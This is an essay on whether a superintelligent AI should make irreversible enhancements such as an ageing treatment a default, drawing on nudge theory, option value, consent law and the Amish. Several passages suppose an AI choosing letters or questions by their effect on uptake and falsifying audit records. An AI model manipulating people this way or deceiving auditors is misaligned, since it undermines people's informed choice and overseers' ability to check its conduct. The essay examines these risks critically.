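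Better agents might resist defaults altogether, but they are programs, and if a superintelligent planner got a copy of one, it could test a million letters on the copy and send the one that worked. It can't do that with a person. Greater intelligence might only give an agent more ways to be persuaded.

A much simpler program would be safer. People could record a standing instruction to refuse every enhancement until they personally withdraw it, and a program that only carried out that instruction would have no judgement for the planner to influence. Their agent could still help them understand the treatment, as long as it had no authority to accept it.

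### Sunstein, the Cosmos Institute and Koralus

Sunstein, the best-known defender of letting AI steer people, argues that his choice engines could reduce "internalities", the harms people do to their future selves, as when a smoker later falls ill. In *Liberal AI*, he says they could do this while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity. He traces freedom of choice to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended it partly because they believed people know their own circumstances better than outsiders do.

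If that were the whole case for freedom, an AI that knew people better than they know themselves would undermine it. The Cosmos Institute replies that Mill also valued freedom because people develop judgement by using it. He compared the mental and moral powers to muscles. Someone who follows a choice engine for ten years may get a better car and better insurance each time, and still end up unable to tell when to overrule it. She can always opt out, but that option becomes less and less useful to her. She would also be easy to exploit if the engine's owners chose to do so.

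This is a serious worry about everyday steering, though the essay has little direct evidence that it happens. A single default, even one for the ageing treatment, would hardly weaken anyone's judgement. The worry matters for enhancement because the AI might make its offer to people who had already spent years accepting its advice about everything else. The cognitive change might improve people's judgement, as a supporter could argue, but on Mill's view they would still have to use that judgement, and they would have acquired it without deciding to.

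Sunstein accepts that officials owe citizens transparency and should avoid manipulation. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also concedes that choice engines might have behavioural biases, which fits what happened in the simulated grocery.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks that people will soon need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face, but that AI steering would give them "autocomplete for life". He also disputes the claim that choice architecture is unavoidable. Many old cities grew up without a planner, and calling their layout urban planning would stretch the term. Similarly, people always choose in some setting, but that doesn't mean somebody must design it to influence them. Sunstein doubts that the distinction between acting and failing to act makes sense. Koralus replies that a government has to draw it unless it is totalitarian, because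 there are many things a liberal government may neither do itself nor stop people from doing.

His alternative is an AI that asks questions, as Socrates did, and helps people examine what they think. Before offering the ageing treatment, it might ask a woman what she would do with another hundred years, or whom she would miss. Steffel and colleagues' later experiments give this some support, since defaults had less influence when people had to explain their preferences.

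Questions can steer people too. An AI that asks about grandchildren before loneliness may get a different answer than if it asked in the reverse order, and a superintelligent AI would know which answer each order would produce. So Koralus's approach needs the same restriction as the letters. The AI mustn't choose its questions based on the decision they will produce. With that restriction, the approach seems better than a default for anyone willing to have the conversation.

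### What the law and the developers require

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

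An honest letter about the ageing treatment could easily escape the ban, since the AI would point out that everything in it was true and that the treatment did people good. The cognitive change is more likely to count as significant harm, but a court would still have to decide that choosing among true statements was a manipulative technique. The Act's preamble says the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, but it gives explicit consent as an example of the standards such treatment should meet, and silence after a letter is not explicit consent.

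Companies that build today's leading models have written their own rules on how those models may influence people. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. It also warns that nudging people towards Claude's own views could have an outsized effect on society because Claude talks to so many of them. OpenAI's Model Spec says that its models must not steer users to pursue the models' own agenda, and counts selective emphasis as a form of steering.

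Anthropic's disclosure test resembles the publicity principle and has the same gap, because an AI might be comfortable disclosing a default that works just as well once disclosed. OpenAI's rule against selective emphasis comes closer to addressing the problem of the two letters. But every letter emphasises something, and the rule doesn't specify how much weight to give each true statement. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may not behave that way.

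### Taking the choice of design away from the planner

Disclosure leaves the AI free to choose among designs, so the remedy has to limit that choice. The example of the two letters is roughly comparable.

| Rule | What it takes away from the AI | Acceptances the AI could bring about, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Nothing | 45 to 70 |
| Public vote on the default | Deciding what silence means | 45 to 70 |
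| Outside audit | Choosing letters by uptake, if auditors can catch it | 45 to 70 if they can't |
| No individual tailoring | Choosing a letter for each person | 55 or 60 |
| Random assignment | Choosing who gets which letter | About 57 or 58 |

A public vote gives the default some legitimacy, but it leaves the wording to the AI. The vote should also come before anyone is treated. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, points to evidence that a default can keep influencing people after it is removed, and suggests that long exposure could make a default more acceptable, so a vote held ten years later would partly measure how used to the default people had become.

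Auditors couldn't follow all of a superintelligent AI's reasoning, but they could inspect the draft letters it rejected and the scores it gave them. If it had consistently rejected the letters that informed people best in favour of those that raised uptake, the records would show it, unless the AI had falsified them.

A ban on tailoring is simple to state and helps a lot in the example, but it would also take away something useful. *Algorithmic Harm* (Sunstein and Bar-Gill, 2026) discusses the benefits people lose when the law forbids personalisation. A heart surgeon and a nineteen-year-old, for example, need different explanations of the same treatment. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design for AI that works alongside people in virtual and augmented reality, makes adapting to the user one of its basic principles, together with openness and the right to override. The AI could keep most of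 the benefit by publishing several versions of an explanation, such as a short one and a technical one, and letting people choose.

Random assignment prevents the AI from matching letters to people, but the AI could still make all the letters lean the same way unless somebody else wrote or approved them. Comparing the two groups can also understate the letters' influence. In the example, 25 people in 100 would change their answer depending on the letter, but the groups would differ by only 5 percentage points, 60 percent against 55, because most of those changes cancel out.

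To find those 25 people, the AI would have to ask each person twice, some weeks apart, with a different letter each time. It could then treat only those who said yes both times, which in the example means 45 people if nobody's views change between letters. The rest could still ask for the treatment at any time, and someone close to death might reasonably need to say yes only once. This would be a good safeguard for the cognitive change, but it can't work under an opt-out rule, because ignoring two letters is no more of an answer than ignoring one.

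## Defaults for changes that cannot be undone

Asking people twice before treating them takes a few weeks, and testing a treatment on volunteers first could take years. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on whether anyone could correct a mistake. Economists use "option value" to measure the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### What waiting is worth

The idea comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by Claude Henry both introduced it in 1974. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. The owner knows roughly what the crops would earn, but nobody knows yet what the forest's species might be worth. An owner who preserves the forest today can still clear it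 later, but clearing it can't be undone.

The same reasoning applies to a permanent change to a person. Suppose that the cognitive change has a 0.7 chance of making someone better off by 10 units and a 0.3 chance of making them worse off by 20. On average, accepting it now is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

That looks slightly better than refusing. But if the person could wait until they knew which result they would get, they would accept only in the good case. Waiting is then worth

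0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7,

less whatever the delay costs. The option value is the difference, 6, so accepting now is right only if the delay costs more than 6.

In general, let *B* be the benefit of the change, which may be negative, and let E stand for the average over the possible results. Someone who learns the truth before deciding can expect E[max(*B*, 0)], and someone who has to decide beforehand can expect max(E[*B*], 0). The option value is

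E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0).

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the value of waiting to learn more before an irreversible choice is never negative and doesn't depend on disliking risk. Even someone who cares only about the average outcome should wait if they lose nothing by waiting. He admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had used the average benefit in their calculations as though nobody would learn any more.

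If the person would know no more in ten years than today, waiting has no option value. Imperfect information has some value. For example, a test that detected two-thirds of the bad cases, with no false alarms, would make waiting worth 5 and the option value 4. Option value varies a good deal in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people valued being able to wait and learn at over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvements.

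### The cognitive change can usually wait

Delaying the cognitive change loses little of its expected benefit. If the benefit of 10 is spread evenly over the next forty years of a person's life, each year of waiting loses 0.7 × 10/40, or 0.175 units. The person could wait 34 years before the total loss exceeded the option value of 6. Option value therefore favours leaving silent people untreated, because the AI can still treat them later but can't restore a mind it has already changed. With fluoridation, a council can at least stop adding fluoride if the evidence for it weakens.

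If everyone waited, though, nobody would learn how enhancement affects people. An opt-in rule lets the keenest people go first, but their experience would be of limited help to others. If 70 percent of volunteers did well and the rest were harmed, the next person would still face a 30 percent chance of harm, unless the AI could work out what distinguished the people who were harmed. Some people may not be able to find out whether an altered mind suits them until they have one.

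The argument from option value also gets weaker as the evidence improves. Suppose that, after many volunteers have tried a treatment, the chance of a good result rises to 95 percent. Accepting now is then worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5, so the option value is only 1, and about four years of delay would cancel it out. Option value is therefore a strong reason not to make a new treatment the default, but once a treatment has worked well for decades, the case against the default would rest mainly on people's right to be asked.

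### When waiting is also final

Delaying the ageing treatment can be as irreversible as going ahead with it, because people die in the meantime. The OECD describes a similar problem with climate change, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and the damage caused by delay can't be undone.

How much a person loses by waiting depends heavily on age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the chance of dying at each age. The table combines those figures with the invented numbers above, assuming that a ten-year trial will reveal whether the treatment is good or bad for a given person. Accepting now is worth 1 at every age.

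| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Chance of dying within ten years | Value of waiting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13% | 1.6% | 6.9 |
| 50 | 0.39% | 5.5% | 6.6 |
| 70 | 1.8% | 24% | 5.3 |
| 80 | 4.6% | 56% | 3.1 |
| 90 | 13.8% | 92% | 0.6 |

A thirty-year-old should clearly wait for the trial, but a ninety-year-old should not, because only 8 percent of people that age live to see the result. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of surviving the trial is at least one in seven. If the trial took five years, 39 percent of ninety-year-olds would survive it and waiting would be worth 2.7, so they should wait too.

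A ninety-year-old probably has less to lose than these numbers imply. On average, a ninety-year-old has 4.6 years left, compared with about 50 for a thirty-year-old. If the ninety-year-old would lose 5 units in the bad outcome instead of 20, accepting now would be worth 5.5, and waiting even two years would be a mistake.

A treated person would still have a yearly risk of death of about 0.07 percent. Subtracting that makes the contrast between ages sharper. A year's delay adds about 0.06 percentage points to a thirty-year-old's risk of dying and 13.7 to a ninety-year-old's. For American women of thirty, whose risk is already only 0.077 percent, waiting a year adds almost no risk.

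The better default could therefore differ by age, especially if people can stop the treatment later. Someone treated by mistake could then go back to ageing, but someone left untreated by mistake might be dead. This does not yet justify immediately treating every ninety-year-old who hasn't answered. During another month of asking, about 1 in 80 people of that age would die, compared with about 1 in 9,500 thirty-year-olds, so the AI should contact the oldest people first, in person and repeatedly. If some still hadn't answered after a few weeks, and nothing suggested that they would refuse, treating them would be easier to defend than continuing to ask while some of them died.

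Age would be a crude trigger for this. A frail person of seventy-five may be closer to death than a fit person of ninety, so the AI should go by each person's own health rather than by mortality tables for whole groups. According to figures from Arias and colleagues, 30 percent of Black Americans aged seventy die within ten years, compared with 14 percent of Asian Americans. A default based on those rates would treat people who had stated no choice sooner in one group than in the other, and many of them would have good reason to resent that.

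### Bostrom on the cost of delay

In his paper on when to build a superintelligent AI, Bostrom puts the number of people who die each day, from all causes, at 170,000. He compares building the AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, success gives people 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

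(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. His later models add progress in safety, tests and a preference for benefits that come sooner. They often favour a short pause once the AI is ready to use, and longer ones when the danger is high. Old and ill people should generally want it earlier than young and healthy ones. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

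Under an opt-in rule, some people would die who would have wanted the ageing treatment but never asked for it. They would number fewer than the 170,000 people who die each day, because that figure includes accidents, which the treatment wouldn't prevent, and because anyone who asked would be treated. At the company that required new employees to choose about their pensions, 5 percent didn't return the form. If the same share of the people who die each day had failed to answer the AI, that would be 8,500 people. Some of them would have refused the treatment, and some would have died anyway, but old people may also be harder to reach than new employees. Losing even a fraction of 8,500 people a day because they didn't reply would be terrible, and this is the best argument for treating the very old differently.

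The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to be offered a thousand years of life at a substantial risk of universal death. He also complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built a superintelligence. That demand suits a gamble that could kill everyone, but the ageing treatment affects people one at a time, so each of them can decide without needing a majority to agree. Häggström is right, though, that a longer life expectancy doesn't show that people want the treatment.

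Some evidence suggests that old people value their remaining time highly. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. This counts against assuming that a ninety-year-old who hasn't stated a preference has had enough of life, though someone who wants another year may not want another thousand.

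Waiting for more evidence can also become a habit. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who decides "not today" every day. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to postpone. The AI, or whoever supervises it, could guard against this by announcing beforehand which trial results would be good enough to proceed. In Bostrom's model with safety tests, the best plan likewise depends on the results rather than a fixed date.

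### Sterilisation, intersex surgery and cochlear implants

American rules on federally funded sterilisation show how the law handles a permanent change to a competent adult. The eCFR's *Informed consent*, a section of the US federal regulations, requires staff to tell patients that doctors consider the operation irreversible, describe the alternatives and explain that they can withdraw at any time without losing any benefits. Staff may not take consent from a woman in labour or from anyone whose judgement is affected by alcohol. *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older*, another eCFR section, requires at least 30 days and at most 180 between consent and operation. Consent expires after 180 days, according to the consent form in the rules of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, a federal health insurance agency.

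So a patient who consents and then does nothing for six months has to start again. Under an opt-out default, the same silence would count as consent. The rules also forbid the sort of penalty that Rakić and Ćirković would impose on people who refuse moral enhancement.

Past abuse is one reason for this caution. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama arranged the sterilisation of two Black sisters, aged 12 and 14. Their mother, who couldn't read, had signed a form with an X, believing it was for contraceptive injections. The federal government tightened its rules on sterilisation later in the decade.

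Explicit consent doesn't prevent all regret. In 1999 Susan Hillis and colleagues reported on more than 11,000 American women who had agreed to be sterilised. Within 14 years, about 20 percent of those sterilised at thirty or younger said they regretted it, compared with about 6 percent of the older women. An AI that permanently changed people who had merely not objected could expect more regret. The higher rate among the younger women is another reason to be slower with the young.

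Waiting periods also do harm. A woman who wants sterilisation straight after giving birth may miss her chance because she signed the form too late. In December 2025 the Oklahoma Health Care Authority (2025) proposed dropping the signed form for non-elective sterilisations, to avoid delaying medically necessary care, while keeping the form and the 30-day wait for elective ones. Option value would support this distinction, since it keeps the wait where delay does less harm.

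Children raise a harder problem because they can't decide yet. Some are born intersex, with sex characteristics that don't fit the usual definitions of male or female. Since the 1950s, surgeons have operated on many of these children in infancy to make their genitals look more typical. Defenders of early surgery say it spares the child stigma and is technically easier, and some adults who had it are glad. Critics, including many intersex adults, say it can damage sexual sensation or fertility and may not match the gender the child grows up to have. In 2015 Malta banned any such surgery that could wait until the child was able to consent, and Germany adopted a narrower ban in 2021. Few good long-term studies compare early surgery with waiting. But waiting usually leaves the decision open, unless the child has an urgent medical problem, such as being unable to pass urine.

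A deaf child who waits until eighteen to choose a cochlear implant loses much of its benefit, because the brain learns spoken language most easily in the early years. Surgeons therefore often fit the device, which stimulates the hearing nerve electrically, by the child's first birthday or soon after. Many Deaf people object that early implants treat deafness as a defect and decide for the child which community to join. The child can later switch the device off, but the surgery can destroy any natural hearing that remained. Whatever the parents decide about the implant, teaching sign language from the start keeps more possibilities open and guards against the worst result, a child with no full language.

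The case for acting early is therefore stronger for implants than for cosmetic surgery on intersex infants. In both cases, however, doctors ask the parents for permission and don't treat a failure to reply as consent.

It is hard to name any system that permanently alters competent adults unless they object. Presumed consent to organ donation applies only after death, and an opt-out HIV test leaves the body unchanged. The eugenic sterilisation laws of the twentieth century were compulsory. Iodised salt may come closest, because it killed older Americans who had never decided to take iodine, but nobody intended that. Without a clear precedent, defenders can't present an enhancement default as a small extension of ordinary medicine. The lack of precedent doesn't prove that an opt-out rule would be wrong, though, since no treatment has ever offered so much to nearly everyone.

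### Making a change less permanent

An AI that could redesign a mind could presumably make a version that wore off. Suppose that it offered the cognitive change for one year out of the forty, and that the harm, like the benefit, built up evenly over time. Someone whom the change suited would keep it and get the full 10. Someone it didn't suit would lose half a unit during the trial and then stop. The trial would be worth

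0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 6.85,

compared with 1 for accepting the permanent version straight away. That is nearly as good as knowing the truth in advance, and it also helps people who can't tell what the change is like until they have tried it. But a one-year trial would miss any harm that took ten years to appear.

The ageing treatment might be reversible from the start. In *Should Clinicians Be Agents of Anti-Aging?*, McKiddy (2025) names metformin and rapamycin among today's candidates for slowing ageing. People take both in repeated doses and can stop. If the AI's treatment also came in repeated doses, people who regretted it could stop and let their ageing resume.

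This would help when argument can't settle whether a change would be harmful. The philosopher Nicholas Agar predicts that people who no longer aged would be so afraid of losing centuries of life in an accident that they would hardly leave the house. Bhattacharya and Simpson (2014) argue in *Life in Over-abundance* that he misjudges how people respond to risk. If Agar were right about some people, they could stop the treatment, and others could learn from their experience before starting it.

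The AI could also divide a permanent change into small steps, so that someone who disliked the second step could refuse the third. But each step of a cognitive change would alter the person who had to decide about the next one. Someone who would have been horrified by ten changes together might accept them one at a time. To guard against this, the AI could let people set a limit before the first step and enforce it even if they later wanted to go on. This would frustrate anyone who had good reasons to change their mind, so the AI could let a trusted friend lift the limit.

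At the end of a trial, the temporary change should lapse unless the person chooses to keep it. If it became permanent unless they cancelled, it would be an opt-out default with a later deadline. It is less obvious when to ask them. A person still under the effect may be too contented to judge it, and a person who has just lost it may miss it for the same reason people miss a drug. The AI could ask at both times and make the change permanent only if they said yes both times.

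The AI could ask people to renew their consent to the ageing treatment every year. Someone who forgot to answer would age a little and could resume treatment when reminded. Requiring people to renew a refusal would be risky, because forgetting would lead to a permanent change. People who could no longer answer, for example because of an injury, would need a different rule, and continuing what they had already chosen seems most reasonable.

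### Approval from a changed mind

A defender of the default may expect people to be grateful afterwards. Gratitude is weak evidence if the treatment produces it. Suppose that the cognitive change helps 70 percent of people and harms 30 percent, but makes nearly everyone more contented. A year later, 95 percent of the people it helped approve of it, and so do 90 percent of those it harmed. Among everyone who approves, the share it helped is

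(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90) ≈ 71 percent.

People who approve of the change are only about one percentage point more likely to have been helped by it than people overall. Among those who disapprove, the change helped only 54 percent, so the AI should give disapproval more weight than approval as evidence.

People can sometimes rationally choose to change their own values. Bhattacharya and Simpson report an argument from the philosopher John Harris about a blind woman who has her sight restored. The operation may profoundly affect what she values, but her choice still makes sense to her and to everyone else. That seems right, and it is a good defence of people who ask for the cognitive change. But the woman chose the operation while she was still blind, so her later pleasure in seeing confirms a decision she had already made. If the AI altered someone by default, that person's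 later pleasure would not confirm any decision of their own.

Better evidence would come from standards that people set before the change. Someone could write down that they hoped to finish their novel, quarrel less with their brother and still enjoy the same music. A year later, their brother could also say whether the two of them quarrelled less.

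## Whether refusal stays possible once most people are enhanced

Refusing an enhancement is easy if it takes only one word, but the consequences depend on how many other people accept. A woman who refuses a cognitive enhancement in the first year it is offered is like nearly everyone she knows. Twenty years later, she may be the only applicant for a job who hasn't had it, so refusing puts her at a much greater disadvantage even though her legal right to refuse hasn't changed.

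### Why refusing gets more expensive

Competition is the most obvious reason refusal may not stay possible. If enhanced people remember more and tire less, employers will prefer them, and people with abilities that would once have earned them a promotion may not even get an interview. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, expects enhancements to confer status as well, partly because richer people will tend to have better ones.

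Services for people who refuse enhancement can disappear without anyone meaning harm. Suppose a clinic for the diseases of old age costs £10 million a year to run. If a million people have refused a treatment for ageing, the clinic costs £10 a year for each of them. If only ten thousand have, it costs £1,000 each, and the health service may close it.

Designers also build for the typical user. If most people could take in a page at a glance, a railway might show each timetable for two seconds. Enhanced people may have innocent reasons to leave out the unenhanced. Sparrow's example is bridge, which adults can't enjoy if one of the players is a small child.

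People may also blame those who refuse. Rakić and Ćirković call people who opt out of moral enhancement "apparently heedless", and think this would count against them when they apply for jobs. Taxpayers might resent paying to care for a frail man who could have stayed young.

### How refusal can collapse

A small model shows how these pressures build on each other. Suppose that the value people place on staying unenhanced ranges evenly from 0 to 10. Refusing costs

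1 + *k* × *s*,

where *s* is the share of people already enhanced and *k* measures how much worse refusing becomes as others accept. The 1 is what refusing would cost if nobody else were enhanced. People refuse when they value it more than it costs, so the share who accept is (1 + *ks*)/10. The population settles down when that share equals *s*, which gives

*s* = 1/(10 − *k*).

| *k* | Share enhanced in the end | Cost of refusing by then |
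|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 2 |
| 8 | 50% | 5 |
| 9 | 100% | 10 |

Half the population refuses enhancement when *k* is 8, but nobody does when *k* is 9, even though the right to refuse is the same. Refusal can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. If people reconsider once a year, 10 percent accept in the first year, 19 percent have accepted by the second and 65 percent by the tenth, each because the disadvantages of refusing now outweigh its value to them.

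A default makes the pressure much stronger. Suppose that *k* is 8 and that 30 percent of people never answer, whatever it costs them. Under an opt-out rule they are all enhanced, so

*s* = 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 + 8*s*)/10,

and the enhanced share settles at about 84 percent. Under opt-in, the same silent people stay as they are, and the share settles at about 16 percent. Without any social pressure, the two figures would be 37 and 7 percent. The default then makes a difference of 30 percentage points, and pressure increases it to 68, because enhancing the silent people raises the cost of refusing for everyone else. The earlier estimate, that a default might decide the outcome for between a quarter and a half of people, could therefore be too low.

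The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *k* for any enhancement. The model also leaves out a good deal. Some people would refuse no matter how much they lost by it, so a share of exactly 100 percent is unrealistic. The clinic suggests that the losses from refusing may rise slowly at first and then steeply. Refusers could benefit from what enhanced people discover or produce, which would reduce those losses. But Martín and colleagues found that people approve of an enhancement slightly more as its use spreads, so people might value refusing less while losing more by it. And if the treatment is permanent, people who gave in can't change back when refusing becomes easier.

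### Whether giving in is voluntary

In *The free market, force and choice* (2009), Serena Olsaretti distinguishes being free to do something from doing it voluntarily. On her account, a choice is non-voluntary if a person makes it because they believe they have no acceptable alternative. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard, such as well-being, and not on the person's tastes.

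Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells two of Serena Olsaretti's examples. Daisy wants to leave a city in the middle of a desert but would die on the way. Nobody prevents her from leaving, so she is free to go, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy's city has a fence that nobody can cross. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes living there and would stay even without the fence.

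Colburn adds that a mistaken belief can make a choice non-voluntary. In his example, a bank manager opens the safe for a robber because she wrongly believes his gun is loaded. Similarly, a man who wrongly thought he would lose his home if he refused the cognitive change would accept it non-voluntarily. For acceptance to be voluntary, an AI would have to tell people accurately what would happen if they refused.

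Colburn also thinks an alternative is unacceptable only if it would do the person serious harm, more than anyone could reasonably expect them to bear. Olsaretti, replying to him in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, accepts his point about belief but argues that the moral character of the options can matter too.

Rakić and Ćirković call their opt-out scheme voluntary. They deny that it punishes people who refuse moral enhancement, since those people use their own rights to give up certain privileges, but the listed consequences of refusal include "various other financial penalties". On Olsaretti's distinction between freedom and voluntariness, they are right that refusers remain free, because nobody stops them from refusing. But a sixty-four-year-old tenant with no savings could lose her retirement benefits and housing allowance. If she accepts enhancement to avoid that loss, her choice is non-voluntary.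 A landlord with a private income could lose the same benefits and hardly notice. Someone who would have wanted moral enhancement anyway accepts it voluntarily, however harsh the penalties are. The scheme is therefore more voluntary for some people than for others, and least voluntary for the poor.

In Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, Anthony de Jasay objects that acceptability is a matter of degree, while Olsaretti's account requires options to be either acceptable or unacceptable. This makes her account hard to apply to a small tax rise, but not to the tenant, whose situation is unacceptable by any reasonable standard.

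The ageing treatment is a more awkward case because anyone who refuses it will eventually die of old age. Death is among the most serious harms, so everyone who accepts the treatment to avoid dying may be accepting it non-voluntarily. Colburn's account of long-term choices helps explain how young people could still accept voluntarily. He says that an alcoholic who gives up drinking to avoid an early death does so voluntarily, because one more drink probably wouldn't kill him. A thirty-year-old can likewise put off the treatment for a year at little risk, but a ninety-year-old may not be able to.

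Even in the ninety-year-old's case, the AI need not have done anything wrong, just as a surgeon does nothing wrong by offering a life-saving operation. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, describes how Olsaretti handles such cases. Suppose you are lost in a desert and a guide offers to let you follow her out. You have no acceptable alternative, but she does you no injustice. If she first makes you agree to work for ten years at subsistence wages, she does you an injustice, because she has deliberately set terms that you are forced to accept. Bornschein doubts that even this guide contributes to forcing you, since she didn't get you lost.

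An AI that offers the ageing treatment unconditionally is like the first guide. A government that takes away people's pensions for refusing moral enhancement is worse than the second guide, because it creates the bad alternative itself. Bornschein's doubt is therefore no defence of Rakić and Ćirković's scheme. Ordinary competition is harder to classify, since no employer intends to force the last unenhanced applicant to accept enhancement. But a superintelligent AI could foresee how its default would harm that applicant, and if it could easily prevent the harm, it would share responsibility for it.

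### Enhancements that go out of date

People who accept enhancement can lose out as well. Sparrow imagines enhancements improving about as fast as consumer electronics, so that one looks clumsy after five years and may have stopped working after ten. People could replace an outdated drug or wearable device, but they may be unable to update a change made to an embryo, an implant that a child's brain has grown up with, or anything that required surgery. Some people may be able to afford the best version only once.

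Sparrow suggests that in such a society, people might be at their peak relative to others for only two or three years in their early twenties, rather than the twenty or thirty years they have now. They would compete furiously during that time and spend the rest of their lives behind younger people with better enhancements, in what he calls an "enhanced rat race". Longer lives would make this worse, because someone with 1,400 years left who spent three of them at the front would be behind for 99.8 percent of the time.

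An outdated enhancement can leave someone worse off than if they had never been enhanced. Sparrow imagines a person who never learned to read because an implant connected them directly to the internet. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt and the implant stops working, that person can't read.

Each person may be rational to accept such an enhancement, because refusing means falling behind at once, but everyone may also be rational to wish that nobody could have it. Economists call this a collective action problem. Sparrow concludes that a majority might be justified in banning enhancements that people can't update. Nearly everyone may lose in this case, unlike in the tipping model, where refusers lose and accepters gain.

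Sparrow's argument depends on the speed of progress. He grants that people might tolerate enhancements that lasted three or four decades, and he sets aside an explosive acceleration in technology. A superintelligent AI might start with a version that nobody could improve much, so that little would become obsolete. But if it kept improving the cognitive change, the people it treated first by default would be stuck with the worst version. It could avoid this by making the change replaceable, as Sparrow recommends for implants, and by letting each person choose when to have it. The ageing treatment would cause less trouble if people took it in repeated doses, because they could switch to a better one.

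### The Amish

The Amish are the best-known people to refuse common technologies on principle. They travel by horse and buggy and avoid much of modern life for religious reasons, and their population is growing. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in North America in June 2026, 32 percent more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of children join the church as young adults.

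Living together protects the Amish from much of the pressure in the model. If *k* is 9 and everyone else in the country is enhanced, a lone individual who refuses faces a disadvantage of 10. But if the disadvantage depends on the share of people enhanced in a person's own community, and only a tenth of that community is enhanced, it falls to 1.9. An Amish congregation has 20 to 40 households, so a member without a car has neighbours without cars, and often an employer without one.

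That 85 percent of Amish stay doesn't prove they are content, because staying is their default. Young people who leave may have little schooling and few friends outside. According to Penn State, those who leave tend to live near Amish communities, which suggests that they don't have to give up everyone they know. Joining is much rarer than leaving, and researchers there found only 154 outsiders who had become Amish in the past 70 or 80 years. People brought up with modern technology apparently find it very hard to adopt a whole community's way of refusing it.

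American law gives the Amish two important exemptions. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court exempted their children from compulsory schooling after eighth grade, at about age fourteen. The Court cited the community's long history of supporting itself, according to Constitutional Law Reporter's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. The Amish can also opt out of Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health insurance programmes for older people, and out of the taxes that fund them.

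That second exemption is open only to members of a recognised sect that has provided for its dependent members continuously since 31 December 1950, according to the Social Security Administration's *Are members of religious groups exempt from paying Social Security taxes?* A community founded by people who refused enhancement could never meet a condition like that. The exemption also doesn't cover Amish employees who work for outsiders. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Allow Members of Certain Religious Sects* (2024) calls this inequitable, because these employees pay for benefits their religion forbids them to accept. Their share of the taxes is normally 7.65 percent of their wages.

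Legislators can take exemptions away too. New York ended its religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019, after a severe measles outbreak, and later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated children. Individual families could still opt out by teaching their children at home, but the community wanted an exemption for its schools because it believes that learning in a group is vital to a child's spiritual development. A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld the law on 30 June in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026). The Amish may appeal to the Supreme Court for a second time, Wooten reported in October in *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* (2026). Their lawyers have said that the Amish will leave the state if they lose, according to Amish America's *Lawyers Say Amish Will Leave New York* (2026).

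### Smartphones, cash and prenatal screening

People who refuse a technology on their own have fewer protections. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 90 percent of American adults had a smartphone, but only 76 percent of those aged 65 or over did. In November 2025 the airline Ryanair stopped accepting boarding passes printed at home, when about 80 percent of its customers were already using digital ones. Much as in the model, it withdrew the old method once most people had given it up, but passengers without a smartphone can still get a free pass at the airport if they have checked in online.

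Cash has followed a similar path. Sweden's central bank found that the share of people who had paid for their latest purchase in cash fell from 39 percent in 2010 to 9 percent in 2020, and Swedish shops may generally refuse it. Philadelphia and New Jersey, by contrast, passed laws in 2019 that require most shops to accept cash, largely to protect people without bank accounts. About 4 percent of American households had no account in 2023. Many of them say they can't afford the minimum balance, so these figures are better evidence about people whom new standards leave behind than about people who object to them.

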